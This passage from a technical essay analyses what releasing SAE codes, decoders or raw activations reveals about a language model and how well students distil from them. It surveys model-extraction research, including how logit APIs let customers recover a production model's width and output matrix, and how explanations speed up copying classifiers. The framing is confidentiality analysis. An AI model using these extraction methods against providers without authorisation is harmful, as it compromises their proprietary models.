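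The length of a raw activation vector gives the teacher's width, and with enough vectors the recipient can also count how many directions the teacher uses. This count can differ slightly from the width. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that its final hidden states effectively fill only 757. Codes alone don't allow such a count, because the provider chooses the number of features freely and 64 strengths per token are too few to show that the teacher has 4,096 dimensions.

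A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a statement is false. With raw activations, the recipient can train probes for properties the provider never thought of, or train a larger SAE that splits the provider's features more finely. A probe on sparse codes may need fewer labelled examples, for the reason given above, but it can't detect a property that the encoder has discarded. Training a second SAE on decoded codes wouldn't recover that property either, because the decoded vector is computed from the code and can't contain more information than the code does.

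Raw activations from two neighbouring layers give the recipient the input and output of the layer between them. The recipient can then train a replacement for that layer on its own, which should be much easier than training a whole network from its final output. The replacement would behave like the original but might have different weights. Codes make this harder because one layer usually changes the residual stream only a little. Suppose that, measured by squared length, the change is 10% of the stream and the codes on either side each miss 10%. If the two errors were independent, subtracting one reconstruction from the other would give an error twice as large as the change itself. Errors at neighbouring layers are probably similar, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

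The last row of the table concerns the output matrix $W$, which turns the final hidden state $h$ (after a normalisation step) into the logits:

$$z = W h.$$

With enough pairs of $h$ and $z$, the recipient can find $W$ by linear regression. If the recipient has codes of $h$ instead of $h$, the same regression gives $W d_i$ for each feature $i$, which is how much the feature raises or lowers the score of every token. The recipient needs the decoder only to go on to estimate $W$.

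Knowing $W$ also makes earlier layers easier to interpret. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to intermediate hidden states, to see how strongly the model already favours "yes" or "no". A recipient with raw activations could do this at any layer, and one with the decoder could do it for each feature's direction.

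### What the decoder and the descriptions add

With the decoder, the recipient can see how the features relate to each other, though it adds no information about a particular token. For example, SmolLM2 has near-identical features for menu markers. If a student is trained only on labels, these features are separate targets, and predicting the wrong one counts as completely wrong. If their decoder directions are nearly parallel, the recipient can see that the mistake hardly matters. Codes alone provide only indirect evidence of this, such as how often two features occur in similar contexts.

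A provider could hide part of this geometry, though not the width, by applying the same secret rotation to every direction before release. The rotation would preserve lengths and angles, so a student would lose nothing, but a recipient could no longer combine the directions with an output matrix obtained elsewhere.

Outsiders without raw activations can't run the encoder, but they could still use its weights to learn something about those activations. Each active feature gives an equation for the activation, and each inactive one gives an inequality. In the worked example, the code leaves a line of possible activations, $(-1.2, -1.6, 1.0) + t\,(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Features 1 and 2 are inactive, so $t$ must lie between about −2.7 and 1.5; its true value is 0.5. A real dictionary with 65,536 features would give 64 equations and more than 65,000 inequalities for 4,096 unknowns. That might narrow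 the possibilities considerably, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Feature descriptions mainly help people understand what is happening inside the teacher. If a feature described as "error in a calculation" becomes active while the teacher processes a flawed proof, the teacher has probably detected the error, even if its answer doesn't mention it. A student trained on numbered features doesn't use the descriptions, but its trainer might use them to select passages where the teacher seems to use a skill that the student lacks. The descriptions can be wrong or too broad, because another model infers them from a few contexts.

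### How one layer determines the layers above

A transformer layer computes its update at position $t$ from the residual stream at that position and, through attention, at all earlier positions. If $x^{(\ell)}_t$ is the state after layer $\ell$, then

$$x^{(\ell+1)}_t = x^{(\ell)}_t + F_{\ell+1}\big(x^{(\ell)}_1, \dots, x^{(\ell)}_t\big).$$

The states after layer $\ell$ at positions 1 to $t$ determine the states after layer $\ell+1$ at the same positions, which determine those after layer $\ell+2$, and so on up to the logits. The state at position $t$ alone is not enough, since later layers also attend to earlier positions. Even the states at all $t$ positions may not be enough if a later layer reads directly from a layer below $\ell$.

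The text also determines everything the teacher computes, and the recipient usually has the text. But starting from the text means reproducing all the teacher's layers, while starting from the states after layer 40 of a 60-layer model leaves only 20 layers to reproduce. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the first 40 layers have made the information in the text more usable. The student doesn't have the teacher's states after training, so it needs to learn the first part of the computation as well. The states can serve as targets for that part, and the teacher's outputs as targets for the rest.

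Sparse codes determine the teacher's later computation only approximately, because the decoded states $\hat{x}^{(\ell)}_1, \dots, \hat{x}^{(\ell)}_t$ differ from the true states at every position. Later layers can dampen or amplify these errors. If the code for a name early in a document is missing a feature, the effect may appear only when a token hundreds of positions later attends to the name.

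### When explanations exposed the model

Older research on image classifiers and other small models shows that information meant to explain a model can help people copy it. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied gradients, which measure how much a classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. For networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units, and under some assumptions about the weights, they proved that on the order of $h \log h$ queries for gradients and outputs are enough to find a model that behaves identically. With outputs alone, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as $d h$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

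They also trained copies of real classifiers. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when trained on predictions alone. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. The advantage was smaller, about a factor of ten, for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger standard image classifiers.

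Much of this saving arises because a gradient contains more numbers than a prediction. It has one for every pixel, or 784 for a handwritten digit, and in the theorem too the number of queries falls by a factor of roughly the number of values in each gradient. So the result doesn't show that a gradient is more informative per number than a prediction. Gradients also reveal the weights more directly than sparse codes do. A token's sparse code describes the teacher's state at that token, and even for a linear model it wouldn't generally reveal the weights.

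Milli and colleagues also tried smoothed gradients, which are averaged over slightly altered versions of the image to make the explanation easier for people to read. Models trained to copy the original learned practically as well from these as from raw gradients. Making an internal signal easier to read therefore doesn't necessarily make it less useful for copying. But an SAE discards much more than smoothing does, so its effect on a student could be quite different.

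Later studies found gains of varying size. Oksuz and colleagues single out one study as a clean comparison because Yan and co-authors trained copies with and without explanations within the same design. The explanations, which scored how much each part of an image mattered, improved the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. In another study, pixel-level explanations did not help. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and that the risk depends on what the attacker sees and already knows.

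Richer outputs also helped when they were not explanations. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. All six that compared training on the target's probabilities with training on its labels alone found that probabilities gave better copies. This may not carry over to models that generate text, since some of Kim and Rush's student translation models did worse with word-by-word probabilities.

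### Output layers recovered from logits

Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could recover the width and output matrix of production language models through an ordinary interface. The logits are $z = W h$, where $W$ is the output matrix and $h$ is the final hidden state, whose dimension is the model's width. The logits for many different prompts therefore have only as many independent directions as $h$ has dimensions, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The attack combined two options that providers offered in early 2024, which let customers see the probabilities of the top few tokens and adjust the scores of chosen ones.

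"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked not to have published, and estimated that recovering one version's full matrix would cost under $2,000. In concurrent work, Finlayson and colleagues measured at most 4,600 to 4,650 dimensions for gpt-3.5-turbo and guessed that its width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two.

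The recovered matrix was correct only up to an unknown linear transformation, because the logits don't show which coordinates the hidden state uses. Removing most of this ambiguity is far harder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did so in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The method's computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. A recipient of raw final-layer activations would need none of this work, because they would already have $h$.

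OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them of the problem. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let customers adjust scores. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes interfaces that typically return up to 20 probabilities, so practice may differ between providers. Under the stricter rules, Ellis and colleagues could still estimate the widths of 32 open models with an average error of 23%, and got four exactly right. For models with billions of parameters, this took more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. The restrictions therefore seem to have made estimating a model's width much more expensive,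 but not impossible.

It is less clear how much harm the original leak did. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the output layer, and no obvious way to extend their method to the layers below. Finlayson and colleagues suggested providers might do well to keep the options, since customers can use them to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model. For sparse codes, the episode is mostly useful as evidence of what providers want to keep secret. OpenAI asked researchers not to publish the width of one model, and the shape of the weight matrix in an SAE decoder for that model would reveal it. SAE codes and raw activations from the middle of a model also carry the results of earlier layers, which an output layer does not, so the lack of practical consequences in 2024 is not good evidence that releasing them would be harmless.

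### Interpretable without being transparent

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), however, argue in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that a company can give true reasons for its decisions while revealing little about the model. They work with models made of explicit rules. Suppose a loan model rejects everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars, including a 19-year-old applicant. The company could explain the rejection as "income below 5,000 and age at most 20". This is true, but it doesn't reveal that older applicants with the same income would be rejected too. Their method keeps each explanation short and adds conditions so that it covers as few other cases as possible. It protected the model effectively in tests with three kinds of attacker, but they expect a persistent attacker to succeed eventually, so the method aims to slow attackers down.

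This may carry over only partly to sparse codes. A narrow reason drawn from a rule-based model can be completely true, but a sparse code is already an approximation, and narrowing it means leaving out active features. Sparse codes also use the same dictionary at every token, so together they describe the teacher consistently, unlike deliberately narrow reasons. Still, the basic distinction seems right. A person who wants to understand one answer may need only a few features at a few tokens, while training a student model would probably require codes for millions or billions of tokens.

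Zhong and colleagues also point out that faithful explanations are more useful to an attacker than unfaithful ones. The same should hold for SAEs, because a dictionary that captures more of what the teacher computes is more useful to an auditor and a better target for a student. A provider therefore can't expect to improve interpretability without affecting leakage.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies on the security of language models offered as services. They conclude from the recovery of output layers, and from the restrictions that followed, that the design of the interface directly determines how confidential the model is. OpenAI's changes altered what a customer could work out about the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo, although the weights themselves were equally secret before and after. By this reasoning, a service that returns raw activations,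 one that returns codes and one that returns descriptions would differ considerably in confidentiality, even with the same teacher.

A published decoder is a separate case because it is a downloadable file. Oksuz and colleagues note that when a company releases an explanation of a whole model, such as a simplified copy, query limits no longer apply and the exposure continues. A provider could stop returning codes, much as OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in 2024, but anyone who had downloaded the decoder would still have it.

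## Measuring reconstruction error and its cost to a student

Researchers measure what a sparse code loses either by comparing the SAE's reconstruction with the original activation or by using the splice test to see how much worse the teacher's predictions become. The same SAE can score very well on one measure and poorly on the other. Neither measures how well a student would learn from the codes, and a drop in the teacher's performance does not necessarily limit the student's.

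### Variance unexplained

The direct comparison gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 1. Many papers report the variance explained instead, which is $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$.

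The share of variance an SAE explains depends on the model, the layer and the text. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports SAEs that explain about 76% of the variance at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and about 82% at layer 31. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), an SAE for the open model Vicuna-7B explains over 99% on held-out text from its own training mixture, but only 94.65% on a benchmark that includes Python code, financial text and German. The unexplained share is more than five times as large on the benchmark. A provider's reported figure may likewise overstate how well its SAE reconstructs specialised text, where a student often most needs help.

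### The splice test

The splice test runs the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at every token and leaves the later layers unchanged. The splice cost is the resulting increase in cross-entropy loss,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CE}} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x).$$

Cross-entropy, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When cross-entropy rises by 0.1 nats, $p$ is typically about 10% lower.

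Many papers, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) among them, also turn this cost into a percentage called the loss recovered,

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so even a mediocre SAE gets a high score. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, an SAE with a splice cost of 0.2 nats would still recover 98%.

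In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. The estimate describes one SAE at one layer, built with 2024 methods, and no provider seems to have published a comparable one for a later frontier model.

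### Why the two measures can disagree

FVU depends only on the size of the reconstruction error, while the increase in the teacher's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in also depends on whether later layers use the part that is wrong. Suppose an activation has variance 99 in one direction and 1 in another, and the teacher's later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces the first direction perfectly and drops the second has an FVU of 1%, yet it removes everything the later layers need. An SAE that keeps the second direction intact and loses half the variance of the first has an FVU of about 50% but doesn't raise the teacher's loss.

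Real models do have loud directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace them to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values attract attention from other tokens and can be mostly independent of the input. In the middle layers of the models they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If that direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

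$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant high-variance direction unexplained. The usual score, based on total variance, therefore understated the error in the remaining directions by a factor of about 890.

On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct the high-magnitude direction. Which features they used depended on each SAE's random initialization. A student trained on these codes would have to learn to predict an arbitrary set of features that carry little information.

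Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activation before passing it to the SAE and add it back afterwards as a separate number. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the degradation from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, with 64 active features in both cases. A provider could do the same with about two extra bytes per token.

Anyone who judges a published SAE by its FVU should therefore check how much the loud direction affects that figure. Delisle and Tan found that, for the SAEs of Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside that direction was typically 2.1 times the total. For Alibaba's Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times the total, but this ratio fell to about 1.03 at the layers tested after they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. For the first Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the FVU outside the loud direction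 was nearly equal to the total.

The two measures also diverge in cases that don't involve massive activations. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers. FVU was roughly the same for all three, but splicing in the reconstruction consistently raised the model's loss more for the residual stream. This is probably because everything the later layers receive passes through the residual stream, whereas a sublayer's output is only one addition to it. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE's squared error grows considerably if it activates many more features at test time than in training, while the language model's predictions degrade less.

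The direction of an error matters too. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount Wes Gurnee's earlier finding that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. The gap disappeared in later work that used differences between pairs of real activations as the random changes, so the extra damage does not seem to be specific to SAEs. Most directions in activation space seem to have little effect on the model's predictions, and SAE errors tend to lie in the ones that have more.

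### Lowering the splice cost

An ordinary SAE minimises squared error, so it may use much of its dictionary for directions that hardly affect the teacher's predictions. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* describes SAEs trained instead to minimise the KL divergence between the teacher's original predictions and those it makes when its later layers run on the reconstruction. On GPT-2 Small and a much smaller model, these end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active features as ordinary ones for the same quality of prediction.

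However, they reproduced the teacher's activations much worse at every later layer. The teacher was apparently reaching similar predictions through different computations. When Apollo Research added a penalty for errors at the later layers, the SAEs still needed fewer features than ordinary SAEs, and their errors at those layers were nearly as low.

McDougall and colleagues used a cheaper version for some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. They trained them on squared error first and then finetuned them briefly on

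$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where MSE is the squared error. The factor $\alpha$ puts both terms on the same scale, so $\beta$ alone sets how much the predictions count.

It isn't obvious which kind of SAE would make the better training target, and nobody seems to have trained students on both. End-to-end codes concentrate on what affects the teacher's predictions, which a student should benefit from learning. But they are fitted to the teacher's later layers, which the student doesn't have. Without the extra penalty, end-to-end training also finds different directions with each new random seed.

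The splice cost also falls if the model adapts to the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and retrained the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a small trainable correction,

$$Wx \;\to\; Wx + ABx,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with few parameters. Training minimised the KL divergence between the predictions with the SAE and the original model's predictions. On Gemma 2, with the open SAEs of the first Gemma Scope release, 15 million tokens of such training closed between 30% and 55% of the splice gap. The remaining cost was between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers.

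In those Gemma Scope experiments, Chen and colleagues trained only the layers after the SAE, so the codes contained the same information before and after training. At least 30% to 55% of the original increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction must therefore have come from later layers that could not use it well, rather than from information missing from the codes. A student's later layers learn together with its earlier ones, so they would have less of this problem.

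The table lists splice costs from 2025 and 2026 for SAEs with 64 active features at a middle layer. The Gemma 2 2B figures come from Chen and colleagues. The others come from Delisle and Tan, who used different text and less training data, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little.

| Model | Method | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary TopK SAE | about 0.12 |
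| Gemma 2 2B | End-to-end SAE | about 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK SAE, adapted model | about 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.115 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Loud direction handled separately | 0.065 |

Converting these increases in loss into a share of training compute requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family, which usually only the developer has.

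Chen and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with and without an SAE in place. The SAE lowered the score from 49.3% to 44.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 70.0% to 64.2% for the 9-billion one, and from 72.1% to 70.9% for the 27-billion one. Adapting the models recovered between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

Splicing SAEs into several layers at once raises the loss far more than splicing in one. Llama-3.1-8B's loss was 2.60 nats with one SAE, 3.55 with three, and almost 10 with five, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. Each SAE after the first encodes a stream that earlier SAEs have already distorted. A provider that publishes codes for several layers would compute them from an ordinary run of the teacher, without SAEs spliced in, so these errors would not accumulate in a student's training targets.

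### What the error consists of

Some of the error comes from features that the dictionary lacks, but a larger dictionary doesn't remove all of it. Engels and colleagues examined the error vectors of several hundred open SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the activation,

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx,$$

and called the predictable part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. An SAE that simply ignored a few directions would have a purely linear error, since the error would be the activation's component along those directions.

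The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This share was smaller for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. The error's length was easier to predict than the full error, and a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length.

The nonlinear part of the error was harder to reduce. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. A slower but more accurate search for each token's code reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, which suggests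 that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE hadn't learned.

When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction in a splice test, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored, so the nonlinear part contains something the teacher uses.

Gao and colleagues' measurements on GPT-4 point to a similar floor. They fitted the FVU of SAEs with $n$ features, $k$ of them active, with the formula

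$$\mathrm{FVU}(n, k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $n$. With 64 active features it is about 0.19, so by this fit an unlimited dictionary would still leave about 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 26% for a dictionary of 16 million features. With 256 active features, an unlimited dictionary would still leave about 17%. These estimates for an unlimited dictionary extrapolate far beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained, but they suggest that a provider can't make the codes complete just by training a bigger SAE.

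Larger SAEs tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so using a larger SAE would still leave the quality of the training target uneven. A provider could publish the length of the reconstruction error vector at each token, so that the student's trainer could give less weight to codes that describe the activation poorly.

The linear part of the error would be easier to supply. A recipient can't compute it from the codes, but the provider could send it separately. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense channel to the SAE, meaning a few ordinary coordinates alongside the sparse features. Sixteen coordinates at 16 bits each would add 32 bytes to the 155-byte record described earlier. Delisle and Tan's separate number for the loud direction is the simplest case of this.

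### Indistinguishable students

If a provider publishes only the codes, a student that learns to reproduce them perfectly may still predict text badly. For example, let the teacher's state have three independent coordinates, $h = (a, b, c)$. At each token, $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 4 with equal probability. The next word is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and $c$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The dictionary has two features, with directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, so the code is $(a, b)$ and the reconstruction, $(a, b, 0)$, omits $c$. The coordinates have variances 4, 4 and 1, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one ninth, or 11%.

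The teacher's logit for "yes" exceeds its logit for "no" by $2c$. It gives the right word a probability of 88%, for a loss of 0.13 nats. The reconstruction sets $c$ to 0, so the teacher gives each word a probability of 50% and its loss rises to 0.69 nats. The splice cost is this increase in loss, about 0.57 nats.

Now take two students with the same kind of state and the same output layer as the teacher. Anna's state, to give the students names, is $(a, b, c)$, and Ben's is $(a, b, 0)$. The loss for matching codes,

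$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} = \|f(h_S) - f(h_T)\|^2,$$

compares the student's code $f(h_S)$ with the teacher's code $f(h_T)$. It is zero for both students at every token, although Anna predicts as well as the teacher and Ben only guesses. A student with the state $(a, b, -c)$ would also match every code, and would give the wrong word 88%. The gradient of the code loss with respect to the third coordinate is always zero, so no number of additional codes would improve Ben. A learned projection between student and teacher, like the one in FitNets, doesn't help either, since it can simply ignore the third coordinate.

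The situation changes when Ben also trains on the text itself, with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}.$$

Ben's text loss is 0.69 nats and Anna's is 0.13, so the students are no longer equal. At Ben's current state, the gradient of the text loss with respect to the third coordinate is −1 when the next word is "yes" and 1 when it is "no", so training pushes the coordinate up before "yes" and down before "no". To make use of this, Ben has to work out the next word from the preceding text, as the teacher does from the same input.

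In the splice test, by contrast, the SAE removes $c$ after the teacher has computed it, and the frozen later layers can't recompute it. If the teacher performs much worse with the splice, that is a good reason not to train a student on codes alone, but it doesn't limit how well a student can do when it also learns from text or the teacher's logits. Even if the splice barely affects the teacher, the student may not succeed, because it still has to learn to predict the codes, often with fewer layers than the teacher used to compute them.

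The student may learn the missing part only slowly from text. In the example, it can learn about $c$ from every token. A real feature might matter at only one token in 100,000, or 10,000 in a billion, and at many of those tokens the next word will also depend on other things. Distillation is supposed to help with such rare knowledge, so an SAE that drops rare features would leave the student without help on some of the hardest material.

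The splice cost limits the student in only one arrangement, where the student replaces just the teacher's lower layers and passes its decoded codes to the teacher's frozen upper layers. Yadla, Samragh Razlighi and colleagues at Apple (2026) used a similar arrangement with full vectors in *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation*. They trained small speech encoders to reproduce the output vectors of larger ones, using squared error and no transcripts. The teacher's existing decoder or language model then turned the student's vectors into text.

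At 2.8-fold compression or more, word errors rose by at most a relative 1.9% for five of the six teacher-student pairs. So a student can learn a full hidden state well enough for another network to use it without adjustment. If the students had learned to output SAE reconstructions instead, even a perfect student would have passed the reconstruction error on to that network. Yadla and colleagues did not compare their continuous target with a discrete one.

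### Learning from 16-byte codes in speech recognition

The best evidence on how much worse a student does with a compressed target, when it also has ordinary training data, comes from an older speech experiment. In *Predicting Multi-Codebook Vector Quantization Indexes for Knowledge Distillation*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2022) wanted to distil from HuBERT-Large, a speech model with 318 million parameters. Its 1,024-dimensional hidden states would have taken up almost 2 terabytes for their full dataset. They compressed each hidden state to 16 bytes, which reduced the total to 7.7 gigabytes.

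Their method uses $N$ codebooks, each of which is a list of 256 vectors. To encode a hidden state, it picks one entry $i_n$ from each codebook so that the sum of the chosen entries comes close to the original,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} c^{(n)}_{i_n}.$$

Small classifiers make an initial choice of codebook entries, and a search then looks for a better one. Each entry takes one byte to record, so 16 codebooks take 16 bytes, compared with 4,096 bytes for the original at 32 bits per number. In SAE terms, this is a dictionary of 4,096 features with exactly 16 active, one from each group of 256, all at strength 1. The student therefore trains on something like a list of which features are active in a sparse code.

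The student had 78 million parameters. A linear layer on its ninth layer of twelve predicted the teacher's choice in each codebook, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}} + \lambda \sum_{t} \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log q_n\big(i_{t,n} \mid h_{S,t}\big).$$

Here $q_n$ is the probability the student gives to the correct entry of codebook $n$ at time $t$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}}$ is the ordinary speech-to-text loss. The codes came from layer 18 of the teacher's 24 layers, the same relative depth.

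Guo and colleagues trained the student on 100 hours of recorded books and measured the percentage of words it got wrong on clear recordings (test-clean) and harder ones (test-other). They tuned $\lambda$ separately for each row of the table.

| Target from the teacher | Bytes per frame | Variance lost | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 6.83 | 18.19 |
| 1 codebook | 1 | 51.7% | 5.67 | 15.77 |
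| 2 codebooks | 2 | not reported | 5.58 | 15.27 |
| 4 codebooks | 4 | 35.6% | 5.39 | 14.68 |
| 8 codebooks | 8 | 27.8% | 5.14 | 14.51 |
| 16 codebooks | 16 | 22.5% | 5.01 | 13.80 |
| 32 codebooks | 32 | 20.6% | 4.99 | 13.68 |
| Full vector, absolute error | 4,096 | 0 | 5.10 | 13.69 |
| Full vector, squared error | 4,096 | 0 | 4.99 | 13.39 |

A single byte per frame loses more than half the variance, but it still gave the student 63% of the full vector's benefit on test-clean and 50% on test-other. With 16 bytes, which lose 22.5% of the variance, the shares were 99% and 91%. That loss apparently mattered very little for clear speech and somewhat more for difficult speech.

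Training on codebook entries was also less sensitive to unstable values in HuBERT's hidden states. These values, which resemble the massive activations in language models, are sometimes as low as −2,000 or as high as 3,000, and training on the full vectors required measures such as limiting them.

This is encouraging for sparse codes, but every student in the table, including the one without a teacher, also learned from transcripts. The students could have learned some of what the codes left out from those transcripts, as in Ben's case, so the experiment doesn't show what codes alone can do. The codebooks were also built only to minimise reconstruction error for a given number of bytes. An SAE has to be sparse, and its makers usually want readable features as well, so it could lose different information even if it lost the same amount of variance.

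The benefit of distillation may also depend on how much other data the student has. With 100 hours of speech, the 16-codebook student made 27% fewer errors on test-clean and 24% fewer on test-other than the student without a teacher. With the full 960 hours, the reductions were 13.8% and 8.2%. Language models usually train on far more text than they could get teacher codes for, which could shrink the benefit further.

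*Enhancing Fully Formatted End-to-End Speech Recognition with Knowledge Distillation* (You, Li and Zerhouni, 2025) later applied the method to newer models. The teacher was an extra-large HuBERT, and the student was a 65-million-parameter Zipformer network that had to produce punctuation and capital letters as well as words. With 16 codebooks, the word error rate fell from 2.42% to 2.20% on test-clean and from 5.55% to 5.23% on test-other. Training took 164 GPU-hours instead of 152, not counting the preparation of the codes. The study didn't include a student trained on the full vectors, so the evidence for a close match between codes and full vectors still comes from the 2022 experiment.

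Their student also made fewer punctuation errors, although the teacher had been finetuned on transcripts without punctuation. On test-other, its punctuation error rate fell from 29.51% to 28.18%. You et al. attribute this to better word recognition, because the student predicts each punctuation mark partly from the words it has already written.

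## Finding what the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary can explain most of the variance in the teacher's activations and still lack a feature for a concept that a specialised skill depends on. Suppose the dictionary lacks all 1,000 rare concepts that a skill depends on, each present at one token in ten million. Together they affect one token in 10,000. If each omission adds an error of 20% of the average variance at its token, the fraction of variance unexplained rises by only 0.002 percentage points. If each omission also raises the teacher's loss at that token by 2 nats in a splice test, the average loss rises by 0.0002 nats, whereas splicing in an ordinary SAE already raises it by about 0.1 nats. Neither measure would show that the skill was missing, so detecting the gap requires searching for particular concepts.

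### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, ran such a search on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To look for a concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt that named it and took the five features most active at the last token. Sonnet then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

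When asked, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The search may have missed a few, since it checked only five features per concept and relied on descriptions written by a model. But Templeton and colleagues think they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set. They estimate that finding every feature at every layer with their methods would take much more computing than training Sonnet did.

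Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it came up. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below

$$p_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{alive}}},$$

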